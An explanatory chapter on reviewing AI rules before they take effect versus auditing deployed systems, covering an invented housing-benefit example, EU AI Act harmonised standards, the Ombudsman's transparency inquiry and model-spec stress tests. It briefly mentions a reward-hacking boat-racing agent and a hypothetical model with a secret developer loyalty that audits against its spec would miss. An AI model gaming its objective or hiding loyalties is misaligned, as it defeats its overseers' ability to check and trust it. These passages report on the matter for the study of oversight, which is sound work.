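# Reviewing AI rules before they take effect and auditing AI systems after deployment

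## What is the difference between reviewing a rule and auditing a system?

Legislatures, standards bodies and AI companies all write rules for artificial intelligence. Some are laws. Others are technical standards, which give engineers the detail that a law leaves out, or model specs, in which a company describes how its own model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. People check these rules and the systems they apply to in different ways. In *ex ante review*, reviewers examine the text of a draft rule before it takes effect to determine whether the text is right. A *post-deployment audit* is a structured check of whether a system already in use behaves as documented.

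Reviewers and auditors both work from a *specification*, a written statement of what a system must do or how it must be built, precise enough to check against. The reviewer looks for faults in the specification, such as a clause that is unlawful, contradicts another clause, is too vague to test, or aims at the wrong thing. The auditor accepts the specification and looks for *deviations*, which are differences between the system's documented and actual behavior.

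An invented example makes this easier to follow. A city pays housing benefit and cannot check every claim by hand, so it plans to buy software that selects claims for a caseworker to look at. The draft specification has three clauses:

1. The system flags every claim with a reported income change above 20%.
2. The system flags at most 5% of claims.
3. No payment stops without a caseworker's decision.

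A careful reader of the draft would have several questions. If more than one claim in twenty reports an income change above 20%, no software can obey both clause 1 and clause 2. Clause 1 covers only reported changes, so a claimant who hides a new job never triggers it, while a seasonal worker who honestly reports every swing in income triggers it repeatedly. Clause 3 leaves open whether a caseworker who approves two hundred stops with one click has decided each one. The reviewer can raise all of this before any software exists, working from the text, its purpose, the other laws that bind the city, and some facts about the people who claim.

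An auditor who arrives a year later needs different evidence, namely the log of flagged claims, the income figures that claimants submitted, and the list of stopped payments, showing whether a caseworker made an entry for each. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards, and they treat access to such records as part of what makes a system auditable. Evidence about the organisation counts too. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, distinguishes behavioural evidence, gathered by watching what a model does, from process evidence about the steps a developer takes to keep the model in line with its spec.

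Reviews and audits also lead to different remedies. A reviewer who finds a fault sends the draft back for rewriting, which takes some time and may cause disagreement. An auditor who finds a deviation can only press for the system to be corrected or withdrawn, when people already depend on it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that repairs to a deployed model have to happen quickly, which they think rules out retraining the whole model.

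According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), an auditor also needs a baseline before starting, which may consist of technical specifications, legal requirements or voluntary ethics principles. Without a settled baseline, two competent analyses of the same data can contradict each other, as happened with COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica argued that its false positive rates showed discrimination against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool satisfied a different notion of fairness, calibration across groups (roughly, that a given score means the same risk whatever the defendant's race). According to Vadlamani and colleagues, each claim was valid under its own fairness specification. More data would not have settled the dispute, because somebody first had to decide which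 measure the tool should meet, and that is a decision about the text of a rule.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows terms from AI safety research that fit both checks. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, the *design specification* is what the designer used to build the system, and the *revealed specification* is the one that best describes the finished system's behaviour. A reviewer compares the design specification with the ideal one, and an auditor compares the revealed specification with the design specification. In a well-known 2016 experiment, researchers at OpenAI rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for scoring points, assuming it would try to finish the course quickly. The agent instead drove in tight circles collecting power-ups, which satisfied the design specification but not the ideal one.

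### Four combinations of rule and system

Reviewing a rule means looking for faults in the rule itself, while auditing a system means checking whether the system's behavior conforms to the rule.

| Rule | System | Ex ante review | Post-deployment audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Conforms | Nothing to find | Nothing to find |
| Sound | Deviates | Nothing to find in the text | Can detect the deviation |
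| Faulty | Conforms | Can detect the fault | Result: full conformity |
| Faulty | Deviates | Can detect the fault | Can detect the deviation, and may expose the fault |

Suppose the housing software automatically stops a payment whenever a caseworker has not answered within fourteen days. That breaches clause 3, but rereading the clause would not reveal it. The auditor finds the breach by matching stopped payments against recorded decisions.

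The case is more awkward when a system perfectly obeys a faulty rule. Suppose most of the city's wrongly paid claims involve income that nobody reported. Software that flags every reported change above 20% does exactly what clause 1 requires, so the auditor certifies it, but caseworkers spend their days checking seasonal workers who reported their income honestly. Treaties can have the same problem. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that a Soviet missile did not break it because the missile came down before completing a full circuit.

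An accurate audit can lead to a bad repair when the rule is faulty and the system also deviates from it. Suppose a bug makes the software skip seasonal workers. The auditor correctly reports a breach of clause 1, the supplier fixes the bug, and the pointless checks begin. But if clauses 1 and 2 conflict, the system will deviate from at least one of them whatever the supplier does, and an attentive auditor will probably notice that the text is the cause. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) allows for faults in the text in its procedure for checking software written by AI agents. A separate agent runs the finished program, compares it with its specification and returns one of three verdicts. One of them, ESCALATE, passes a genuine ambiguity in the specification to a human operator. This check takes place before the program is used, but an auditor of a system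 in service can likewise report a fault in the text without having any basis for choosing the better text.

The line between "sound" and "faulty" rules is less clear than those words suggest, because rules work through proxies, and proxies almost always catch too much or too little. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives the example of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving. It is still a better rule than "drive safely", because drivers can follow it and police can enforce it. So a reviewer who finds that clause 1 catches some harmless claims must still judge whether the rule's simplicity justifies the mismatch before calling it faulty.

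The same distinction applies, under different names, to the documents AI companies write for themselves. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses the frameworks in which developers of the most capable models set out how they will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. Despite its name, a compliance review therefore belongs with auditing, although it examines a company's conduct more than a system's behaviour. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction within AI alignment, separating the normative problem of deciding what an AI system ought to do from the technical problem of getting the system to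 do it.

A system can therefore comply with a weak document. Chan gives the example of a developer that has built a secret loyalty into its model. The developer would be unlikely to disclose this in a published spec, so evidence that the model follows the spec would not show that the loyalty is absent. Chan also worries that pressure to demonstrate adherence could push developers to describe behaviours vaguely or leave out the ones that are hard to get right, which would improve audit results but make the rule worse.

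### Why the order in time does not settle it

Reviewing a rule and auditing a system differ in more than timing. A reviewer asks whether the text of the rule is right, and officials can do this long after the rule takes effect, often with good reason. US export controls on "supercomputers" started from a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991, and the government had to keep raising it, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000, as ordinary computers got faster. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends periodic reviews for this reason, but concedes that agencies often treat existing reviews as a formality. Compliance checks can happen well before anyone uses a system.

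*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes *rule timing*, the stage of an algorithm's life that a rule governs, from *scrutiny timing*, the stage at which somebody assesses compliance with that rule. Each can be ex-ante (before training), ex-interim (after training but before deployment) or ex-post (after deployment).

Gillis and colleagues use the example of a lender that trains a model to approve or refuse loans. A ban on using certain personal characteristics as inputs is an ex-ante rule. A regulator can check compliance when licensing the lender, in a conformity assessment just before launch, or after the deployed model has produced large racial disparities. A requirement that the trained model pass a stress test is an ex-interim rule, which a regulator can check before or after launch. A limit on disparities in actual lending is an ex-post rule, which a regulator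 can check only after the lender has made loans. Of the nine pairings of rule type and review stage, three are impossible because a regulator cannot assess conduct that has not yet taken place. The scheme fits existing law quite well. As Gillis and colleagues read Article 79 of the EU AI Act, authorities can examine a system in use for compliance with obligations that applied before it was trained.

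"Ex-ante" in this scheme means before training, whereas ex ante review takes place before a rule takes effect. Gillis and colleagues class a limit on disparities in lending as an ex-post rule, but its draft text can still go through ex ante review.

*Pre-deployment testing*, the testing of a finished system before release, falls under ex-interim scrutiny. Like ex ante review, it happens early, but the two have little else in common. The tester examines a system and takes the rule as given, much as an auditor does, but the system is not yet in real use. In the housing example, a tester could check clause 1 before launch by feeding the software made-up claims. Clause 2 is harder to check because the share of flagged claims depends on who applies and what happens to their incomes, and clause 3 depends on how busy caseworkers behave. Vadlamani and colleagues make the more general point that testing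 beforehand cannot fully anticipate how data will shift, how users will respond to a system's outputs, or what unplanned uses people will find. Testing can also be hard to distinguish from auditing because, as Gillis and colleagues acknowledge, the moment of deployment is hard to pinpoint when developers try out a system repeatedly or on a small scale.

The scheme is useful, but it leaves out ex ante review. Each of its six possible pairings is about when someone checks compliance with an existing rule. The economic model later in the chapter does let a regulator choose the rule that best serves its own goals, but it assumes the regulator already knows what each rule would achieve. An ex ante reviewer asks whether the rule should be followed at all. The city could pass every check of clause 1, from procurement to daily operation, and still flag the wrong people.

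### Two older versions of the distinction

Software engineers have drawn a similar distinction, between verification and validation, for decades. Lecture slides from UC Irvine, drawing on a 1984 article by the engineer Barry Boehm, summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, define verification as checking that an implementation is consistent with its specification, and validation as assessing how far a system meets its users' real needs. They insist on the difference because the people who write specifications make mistakes. In their terms, a system that matches its specification is "dependable" and one that meets its actual goals is "useful", so the housing software could easily be dependable but useless.

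Validation can also happen before a product is finished. A NASA handbook describes validating requirements as a way to make sure that engineers have defined the right behaviours before the main planning and building begin, which is very close to reviewing a rule before it takes effect.

The match is not exact, though. Validation also includes comparing a finished product with its users' needs, which is neither reviewing a text nor auditing against one. Pezzè and Young count checking a specification for contradictions and ambiguities as verification, but this is also part of an ex ante reviewer's job. Pezzè and Young also treat "specification" and "implementation" as roles that a document can play in turn. A technical standard implements a law and then serves as the specification for a product. Someone who compares a draft standard with the law behind it is therefore both verifying the standard,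 in their sense, and reviewing a rule.

US auditors of listed companies make a similar distinction when they examine internal controls, the procedures a company uses to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. Under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard *AS 2201*, they test each selected control for both design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. *Design effectiveness* is whether the control would meet its objective if competent people operated it as prescribed. *Operating effectiveness* is whether it actually operates as designed. Suppose a company requires a second signature on every payment above a million dollars. If the fraud risk lies in thousands of small payments, the design is deficient even if every required signature is properly given. If the design is right but the second manager signs blank forms, the operation is deficient. For both tests, the auditor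 questions staff, observes operations and inspects documents. For operating effectiveness only, the standard adds re-performance, in which the auditor independently carries out the control again.

Here one auditor handles both questions in a single engagement, and the controls are already running, which is another reason not to define the two functions by when they happen. The auditor can also judge the design against a fixed control objective, such as preventing or detecting a misstatement in the accounts. AI rules often lack such a target, and the housing draft has none. Its purpose may be to recover overpayments, to save caseworkers' time, or to find people who receive too little. Until the city decides which, a reviewer can show that clauses 1 and 2 might conflict, but cannot show that 20% is the wrong figure.

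## How is a public rule for AI reviewed before it takes effect?

The city in the housing example had not decided what its software was for, so no reviewer could tell whether 20% was the right figure. The European Union avoids part of this problem by first setting out the purpose in law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, states in general terms what *high-risk* AI systems must achieve. These include many systems used in hiring, policing and decisions about public benefits. At the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, private standards bodies then write *harmonised standards* that supply the technical detail. Commission officials compare each finished standard with the law before the standard gains legal force.

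A standard gains that force when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A company that follows a cited standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission noted in its revised request for the AI standards that the presumption applies only to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", so a provider that follows a standard on record-keeping must still show by other means that its system is accurate.

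Harmonised standards are formally voluntary. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. According to the letter, following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way for a company to show that it complies. A fault in a cited standard can therefore end up in many products, each presumed lawful.

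### From request to citation

The European Commission described the procedure in detail in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. It starts with a formal request. In May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, the Commission sent its first request for AI standards to two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. It replaced that request in 2025 to match the final law. The new request covers the Act's articles on data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, along with the provider's quality management and the procedure for assessing conformity.

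JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. Its experts come from national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, including five from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but have no vote and write none of the text. CEN and CENELEC also report to the Commission every six months.

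Officials attend committee meetings so that they can catch faults while the text is still easy to change. The European Commission used to rely on outside consultants to assess harmonised standards, and it acknowledged that quality problems serious enough to cause rejection or another round of revision were common then. The drawback of attending is that officials who helped a committee understand the law may later have to judge whether the committee understood it, and the AI Office's compliance unit has both jobs.

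Once the committee has a complete draft, CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry. Anyone may comment through a national standards body, and organisations with partner or liaison status may also comment. JTC 21 has 17 such organisations, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. They include the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The national members of CEN and CENELEC then hold a formal vote, and the two organisations ratify the text.

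At this point the document is a European standard, but it does not yet give anyone a presumption of conformity. The European Commission first assesses whether it satisfies the law and the request and, if it does, publishes a decision citing it. These decisions can give very little reasoning. In one on a standard for biobanks, which store biological samples for research, the Commission recorded that it had assessed the text together with CEN, the organisation responsible for the standard, and that the standard "satisfies the requirements which it aims to cover". The Commission did not identify which clauses, if any, had caused problems.

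If a standard fails the assessment, the Commission can withhold the citation. It can also write its own *common specifications* under Article 41 of the AI Act. In February 2026 it had no plans to write any, but said it would reconsider if finished standards failed the assessment.

After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can still lodge a *formal objection*, arguing that the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. By then companies may already have built products to the standard, so an objection is more disruptive than a comment during the enquiry would have been.

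### What the assessors look for

The European Commission's assessors use a checklist that the Commission originally agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the outside consultants. The table pairs the criteria the Commission described with invented housing-software clauses that would fail them.

| Criterion | A clause that would fail |
|---|---|
| The requirements are coherent with EU law | "Caseworkers may not override a flag" (the AI Act requires that human overseers can disregard a system's output) |
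| The text does not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably | "Software that only selects claims for checking is not high-risk" |
| The wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices | "The system flags large changes in income" |
| Tests are reproducible and show compliance objectively | "A panel of experienced caseworkers finds the flags reasonable" |
| Requirements concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company | "The supplier employs at least three data scientists" |

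The criteria on wording and tests are the most useful ones to whoever audits the system later. If two laboratories can run the same test on the same system and get different results, an auditor's finding of a deviation will be hard to defend. Meeting both criteria doesn't guarantee a sensible rule. Clause 1 of the housing draft, the 20% rule, would meet them despite its faults.

The final criterion is hard to apply to some AI standards. A quality management standard describes how a company should organise its work, which looks very much like a requirement on the operator. But Article 17 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, so a standard that supports Article 17 almost has to cover how a company organises its work. The Commission did not explain in its reply how assessors should apply the criterion here. The sensible reading is probably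 that coherence with the law comes first.

About a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its Joint Research Centre tested the checklist in February 2025 by reviewing all the draft AI standards then in progress. They found problems with the standards' structure, their scope, the level of detail in their technical requirements, and how they related to one another. Problems between standards are particularly hard to find when reviewers read one document at a time. A standard on risk management and another on accuracy can each look reasonable alone, as clauses 1 and 2 of the housing draft do, and still give a provider conflicting instructions.

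The European Commission described these findings only in general terms, without saying how many faults the officials found or how the drafters fixed them. The exercise is therefore good evidence that reading a draft finds faults, but only weak evidence of how many it misses. The Ombudsman asked to inspect the results of any interim review, so someone outside the Commission could have looked at them.

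In a second review, the European Commission judged an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because its concept of risk and the overall objective of its management system differed fundamentally from the Act's. The standard, published in 2023 by the two main international standards organisations, specifies how an organisation should set up a management system for AI. Adopting it would have saved a lot of drafting.

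ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act both use the word "risk", so it is easy to miss that they mean different things by it. International management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, and aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose the housing software wrongly stops payments to a small group of tenants who rarely complain. A supplier that manages risk to its own objectives might rank this low because it doesn't threaten revenue or reputation. Under the AI Act, the harm to the tenants counts even if the supplier loses nothing. An auditor could certify that the supplier fully follows ISO/IEC 42001 and still miss this problem, because it results from the choice of standard.

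The European Commission can check that CEN and CENELEC followed the required procedure and that a draft's content matches the law. If both hold, the Commission said, it has no power to interfere with the technical substance. This works well when the law is precise, but Article 15 of the AI Act asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and comparing a draft with that word will not show whether an error rate of 2% or 5% is right. The European Ombudsman made the same point in her opening letter, writing that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems, as well as technical ones. Turning "appropriate" into a number inevitably means interpreting the law to some degree, despite what the checklist says about avoiding interpretation. In such cases the experts in the committee are deciding policy, so it matters a good deal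 who they are.

### The first cited standard and the postponed deadlines

One AI standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems, has now been through the whole procedure. It serves the purpose for which the Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. It applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, and covers how they define, implement and maintain a quality management system. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

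The final step took about three months, while the whole process took more than three years from the first request. EN 18286 is one of a larger suite of standards, and following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity on system accuracy or data quality.

These delays nearly left companies with binding obligations and no cited standard. Under the original timetable, most duties for high-risk systems would have started on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the adoption of EN 18286 and ten weeks before its citation. The Commission had told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the slow progress in JTC 21 and might issue guidance to fill the gap. Legislators instead moved the dates through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July, which amends the AI Act to simplify its implementation.

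*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and public benefits, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months longer than before. High-risk systems built into products that other EU safety laws already cover have until August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

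The new dates leave almost fourteen months between the citation of EN 18286 and the first obligation. Governments and the Parliament can use that time to study the standard and object before any provider has to comply with Article 17. They will have less time to review other standards, depending on when the Commission cites them, and if those standards are delayed long enough, the original problem will return.

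The procedure may also change, because by early October 2026 the Commission had proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs the steps described above. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank concerned with open technology. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and until they do the 2012 regulation continues to apply.

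### Who writes the drafts, and who can read them

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards and that the public could not see who was writing them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to have consultants disclose which clients they represented.

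Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Commission disagree about who sits on JTC 21. In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and reported that 55% of them came from companies or consultancies. The Commission responded by citing a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

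Both majorities could be accurate. The counts date from different times, and a questionnaire may reach different people from those on a membership list. The results also depend heavily on who is classed as independent. A self-employed expert who advises technology companies could be a consultant in one count and an independent in the other, and nobody can say which label is fairer without knowing the expert's clients. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the Commission holds no official statistics of its own and CEN-CENELEC keeps the questionnaire results on a platform that requires a login.

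Even an agreed headcount would not measure influence. Small Business Standards, an association that represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU funds some of this work, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for standards in all fields, not only AI. Yet the European Commission conceded that such organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. A large company can more easily pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years.

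The Commission also defended industry's role because companies have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It rejected using the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because these would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a reasonable objection to banning people with an interest in the outcome, but a much weaker one to publishing who employs them.

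The dispute is also about confidentiality. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the bodies that cooperate in their work. Their code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to inform a wider public about the work, says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for agendas, minutes and affiliations, the responsible department replied that it did not hold them. Several of the department's officials can log in to the platform where CEN-CENELEC keeps the committee's documents, but the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

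*James Elliott Construction* (2016), one of two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice that shaped the legal argument, arose from an Irish dispute over defective building stone. The Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, partly because the Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and check the result before publication. The European Ombudsman found the ruling difficult to reconcile with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how standards bodies produced them. In reply, the Commission accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that the technical content belongs to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

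In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the European Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, since people need to be able to read the law. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the drafting of standards should be equally open. The Commission disagreed, reasoning that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited and so is not part of EU law, which means the judgment does not apply before then. It added that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC, which depends on selling standards.

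The Commission's reading is a natural one, but it means that the public gains its right to see a standard only on the day the Commission finishes reviewing it, which is odd for *ex ante* review. Before then, outsiders have the public enquiry. Even then, the draft is not always free. DIN (2026) lists the German and English edition of the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80, although some national bodies let people read drafts online for free while comments are open. A draft also does not show who proposed a threshold or which alternatives the committee rejected, details that would help a reader judge whether a discretionary choice was a good one.

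In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman had no complaint about most of what she saw. She wrote that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts at inclusiveness, but she considered access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants unresolved because the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards.

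In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before it approves them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested how. She announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

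The decision deserves some weight because the Ombudsman's team inspected documents that the public cannot see. But she was judging the Commission's conduct, not the quality of any particular standard. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which itself has limited influence over private standards bodies.

### Two reviews of draft laws

Governments also review draft laws before adopting them, and reviewers may look for different faults. Under Directive (EU) 2015/1535, an EU member state that plans a technical regulation on products or online services must first send the draft to the Commission, which posts it in a public database. The state must then normally wait three months before adopting it, during which the Commission and the other member states can comment. If one of them issues a *detailed opinion* arguing that the draft would obstruct trade within the EU, the wait increases to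 four months for rules on online services and six for rules on products, and the state must say what it will do about the objection.

The reviewers include governments whose own companies might lose business, which gives them a reason to read closely. If a state skips the review by failing to notify a technical regulation, national courts must refuse to apply the regulation against individuals, as the Court of Justice held in its 1996 *CIA Security* judgment. Anyone can read the draft from the start, which is not true of a harmonised standard. But the reviewers mainly look for barriers to trade and conflicts with EU law, so a national rule could pass easily and still be impossible to test.

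Denmark's review comes closer to checking whether a rule is testable. Since July 2018, its ministries have had to assess whether each new bill is *digital-ready*, meaning that public authorities could administer it with digital systems. They apply seven principles, including simple and clear rules, concepts that mean the same thing across authorities, and the possibility of automated processing. A secretariat in the national digitisation agency examines the drafts, and ministries describe the administrative consequences in the notes to a bill. If one law counts income by the month and another by the year, for instance, it is much cheaper to discover this before anyone has built the software.

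The housing draft would do rather well under Denmark's seven principles. Clause 1 gives a number and relies on data the city already holds, so a programmer could implement it in an afternoon. Clause 3 would raise questions about what counts as a caseworker's decision. The principle on preventing fraud and error might lead a reviewer to ask about unreported income. But none of the seven would lead a reviewer directly to the seasonal workers, whose honest reports a computer can process without difficulty.

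## How can a draft specification be tested before it binds anyone?

The housing draft did rather well under Denmark's seven principles, although two of its clauses may be impossible to obey together. A city can find such faults by testing the draft on readers, invented cases and old records while the text is still easy to change. Some of these tests take one person an hour and others take a programmer weeks, so it makes sense to start with the quickest.

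### Five tests of the housing draft

The test that takes the least effort is for a reviewer to read the draft and mark every term that two people could understand differently and every pair of clauses that could apply to the same claim. The reviewer would mark "income change" in clause 1, for example, because the draft gives no baseline. A waiter who earns €1,000 in May, €1,300 in June and €1,000 in July has two changes above 20% if the city compares each month with the one before. If he earns the same every summer and the city compares each month with the same month a year earlier, he has none.

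The reviewer can then ask what observation would show a breach of each clause. Clause 2 limits flags to 5% of claims but doesn't specify a period. If the limit applies to each day, one flag among ten claims would breach it, but if it applies to the whole year, the software could flag a fifth of January's claims and still comply. To prove a breach of clause 3, an auditor would need a record of each caseworker's decision, which the draft doesn't require anyone to keep.

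OpenAI uses a similar test for its Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the spec, allowing for judgement calls at the margins. Much of Claude's constitution would fail a strict version of this test, by design. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic accepts that specific rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and testable, but argues that models can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. It therefore keeps firm rules for a few "hard constraints", such as never giving significant help with a bioweapons attack, and otherwise explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement. A reviewer who insisted that every sentence be one a model could observably breach would push the document towards the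 rigid rules that Anthropic wanted to avoid.

The third test needs several people. The city could give two caseworkers the same thirty invented cases and ask them separately whether clause 3 has been broken in each. In one case, a caseworker might approve two hundred stops with a single click. The people who wrote the draft are poor subjects because they remember what they meant.

Simple percentages overstate how well readers agree, because two people guessing at random will also agree some of the time. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

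kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the caseworkers agree on 24 of the 30 cases, or 80%, and each finds a breach half the time. They would agree on 50% of cases by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The six disputed cases are probably more useful to the drafter than the kappa score, because they show which words need fixing.

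The fourth test is to run the draft on past data. Suppose the city received 10,000 claims last year and 800 of them reported an income change above 20%. Clause 1 requires the software to flag all 800, but clause 2 allows at most 500, so no system could have satisfied both.

Translating the draft into code or logic usually takes the most work, because somebody has to settle every ambiguity before a program will run, but this also exposes faults that readers miss. A programmer implementing clause 1 would divide the change in income by the old income. The division fails for anyone who had no income before, such as someone starting a job after a year of unemployment, though the city would surely want to know about the job.

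Once the clauses are formulas, a reviewer can also use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. The reviewer can have it search for a caseload that leaves the software with no lawful set of flags. A single claim with a 25% change is such a caseload, because flagging it means flagging 100% of claims, which breaches clause 2, and ignoring it breaches clause 1. Checking only whether clauses 1 and 2 can both hold would miss this conflict, because they do both hold in some cases, such as a year when nobody's income changes. The solver shows only that such caseloads are possible, so the city would need last year's records to judge whether to expect them.

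The city now has to choose between paying for more checks and leaving some claims unchecked. If it can afford to check only 5%, it might redraft the clauses like this:

| Clause | First draft | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system flags every claim with a reported income change above 20%. | Each month, the system lists the claims whose reported income differs by more than 20% from the same month a year earlier, and those that report income where the earlier month shows none. It ranks them by the amount of benefit at stake. |
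| 2 | The system flags at most 5% of claims. | The system flags claims from the top of the list until the list ends or one more flag would exceed 5% of that month's claims. It flags no others. |
| 3 | No payment stops without a caseworker's decision. | No payment stops until a caseworker has opened that claim and recorded a reason for stopping it. |

Software can obey the new clauses 1 and 2 with any caseload, even in a month with ten claims, when it would flag none. Of last year's 800 changes, at least 300 would have gone unflagged. But the new baseline will alter the figure of 800, so the city should run the redraft on the old records again.

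The redraft still misses the claimant who hides a job. Past records might reveal this too, if the city knows from another source, such as tax data, which claims it overpaid. But the city still hasn't settled the software's purpose, so it can't tell whether a low number of overpayments among the flagged claims is a fault in the rule. These tests can't show whether an aim is right, because they only check a rule against an aim that has already been chosen.

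They also cannot show that the finished software will follow the text. For instance, only a check of the system itself would reveal the automatic stops after fourteen days.

### A stress test with 300,000 dilemmas

Model specs contain few numerical thresholds like 5%, so a drafter can't simply count how many past conversations break them. A drafter can still give the same cases to many readers, including AI models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looking for requests in which two reasonable principles conflict.

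The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that earlier work had extracted from real conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs from this list and had three models (Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) write a user request for each pair that would force a trade-off between the two values. The first versions were often neutral, so the researchers also generated two variants of each in which the user plainly favours one of the values. In one example, a user has thirty minutes before a board meeting and wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats.

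Zhang and colleagues had more than 410,000 scenarios after discarding refusals and incomplete attempts. Their main results are based on a more varied subset of about 300,000.

Twelve models then answered every request: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The researchers had Claude 4 Opus write a scale for each value in each scenario, from 0 (the answer strongly opposes the value) to 6 (it strongly favours it), with a description of a typical answer at each step. Claude 4 Opus then matched the real answers to these descriptions, because asking a model directly for a score tends to give inconsistent results.

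A scenario's disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations, one for the models' scores on each of the two values. If six models score 5 on a value and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. At least one pair of models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

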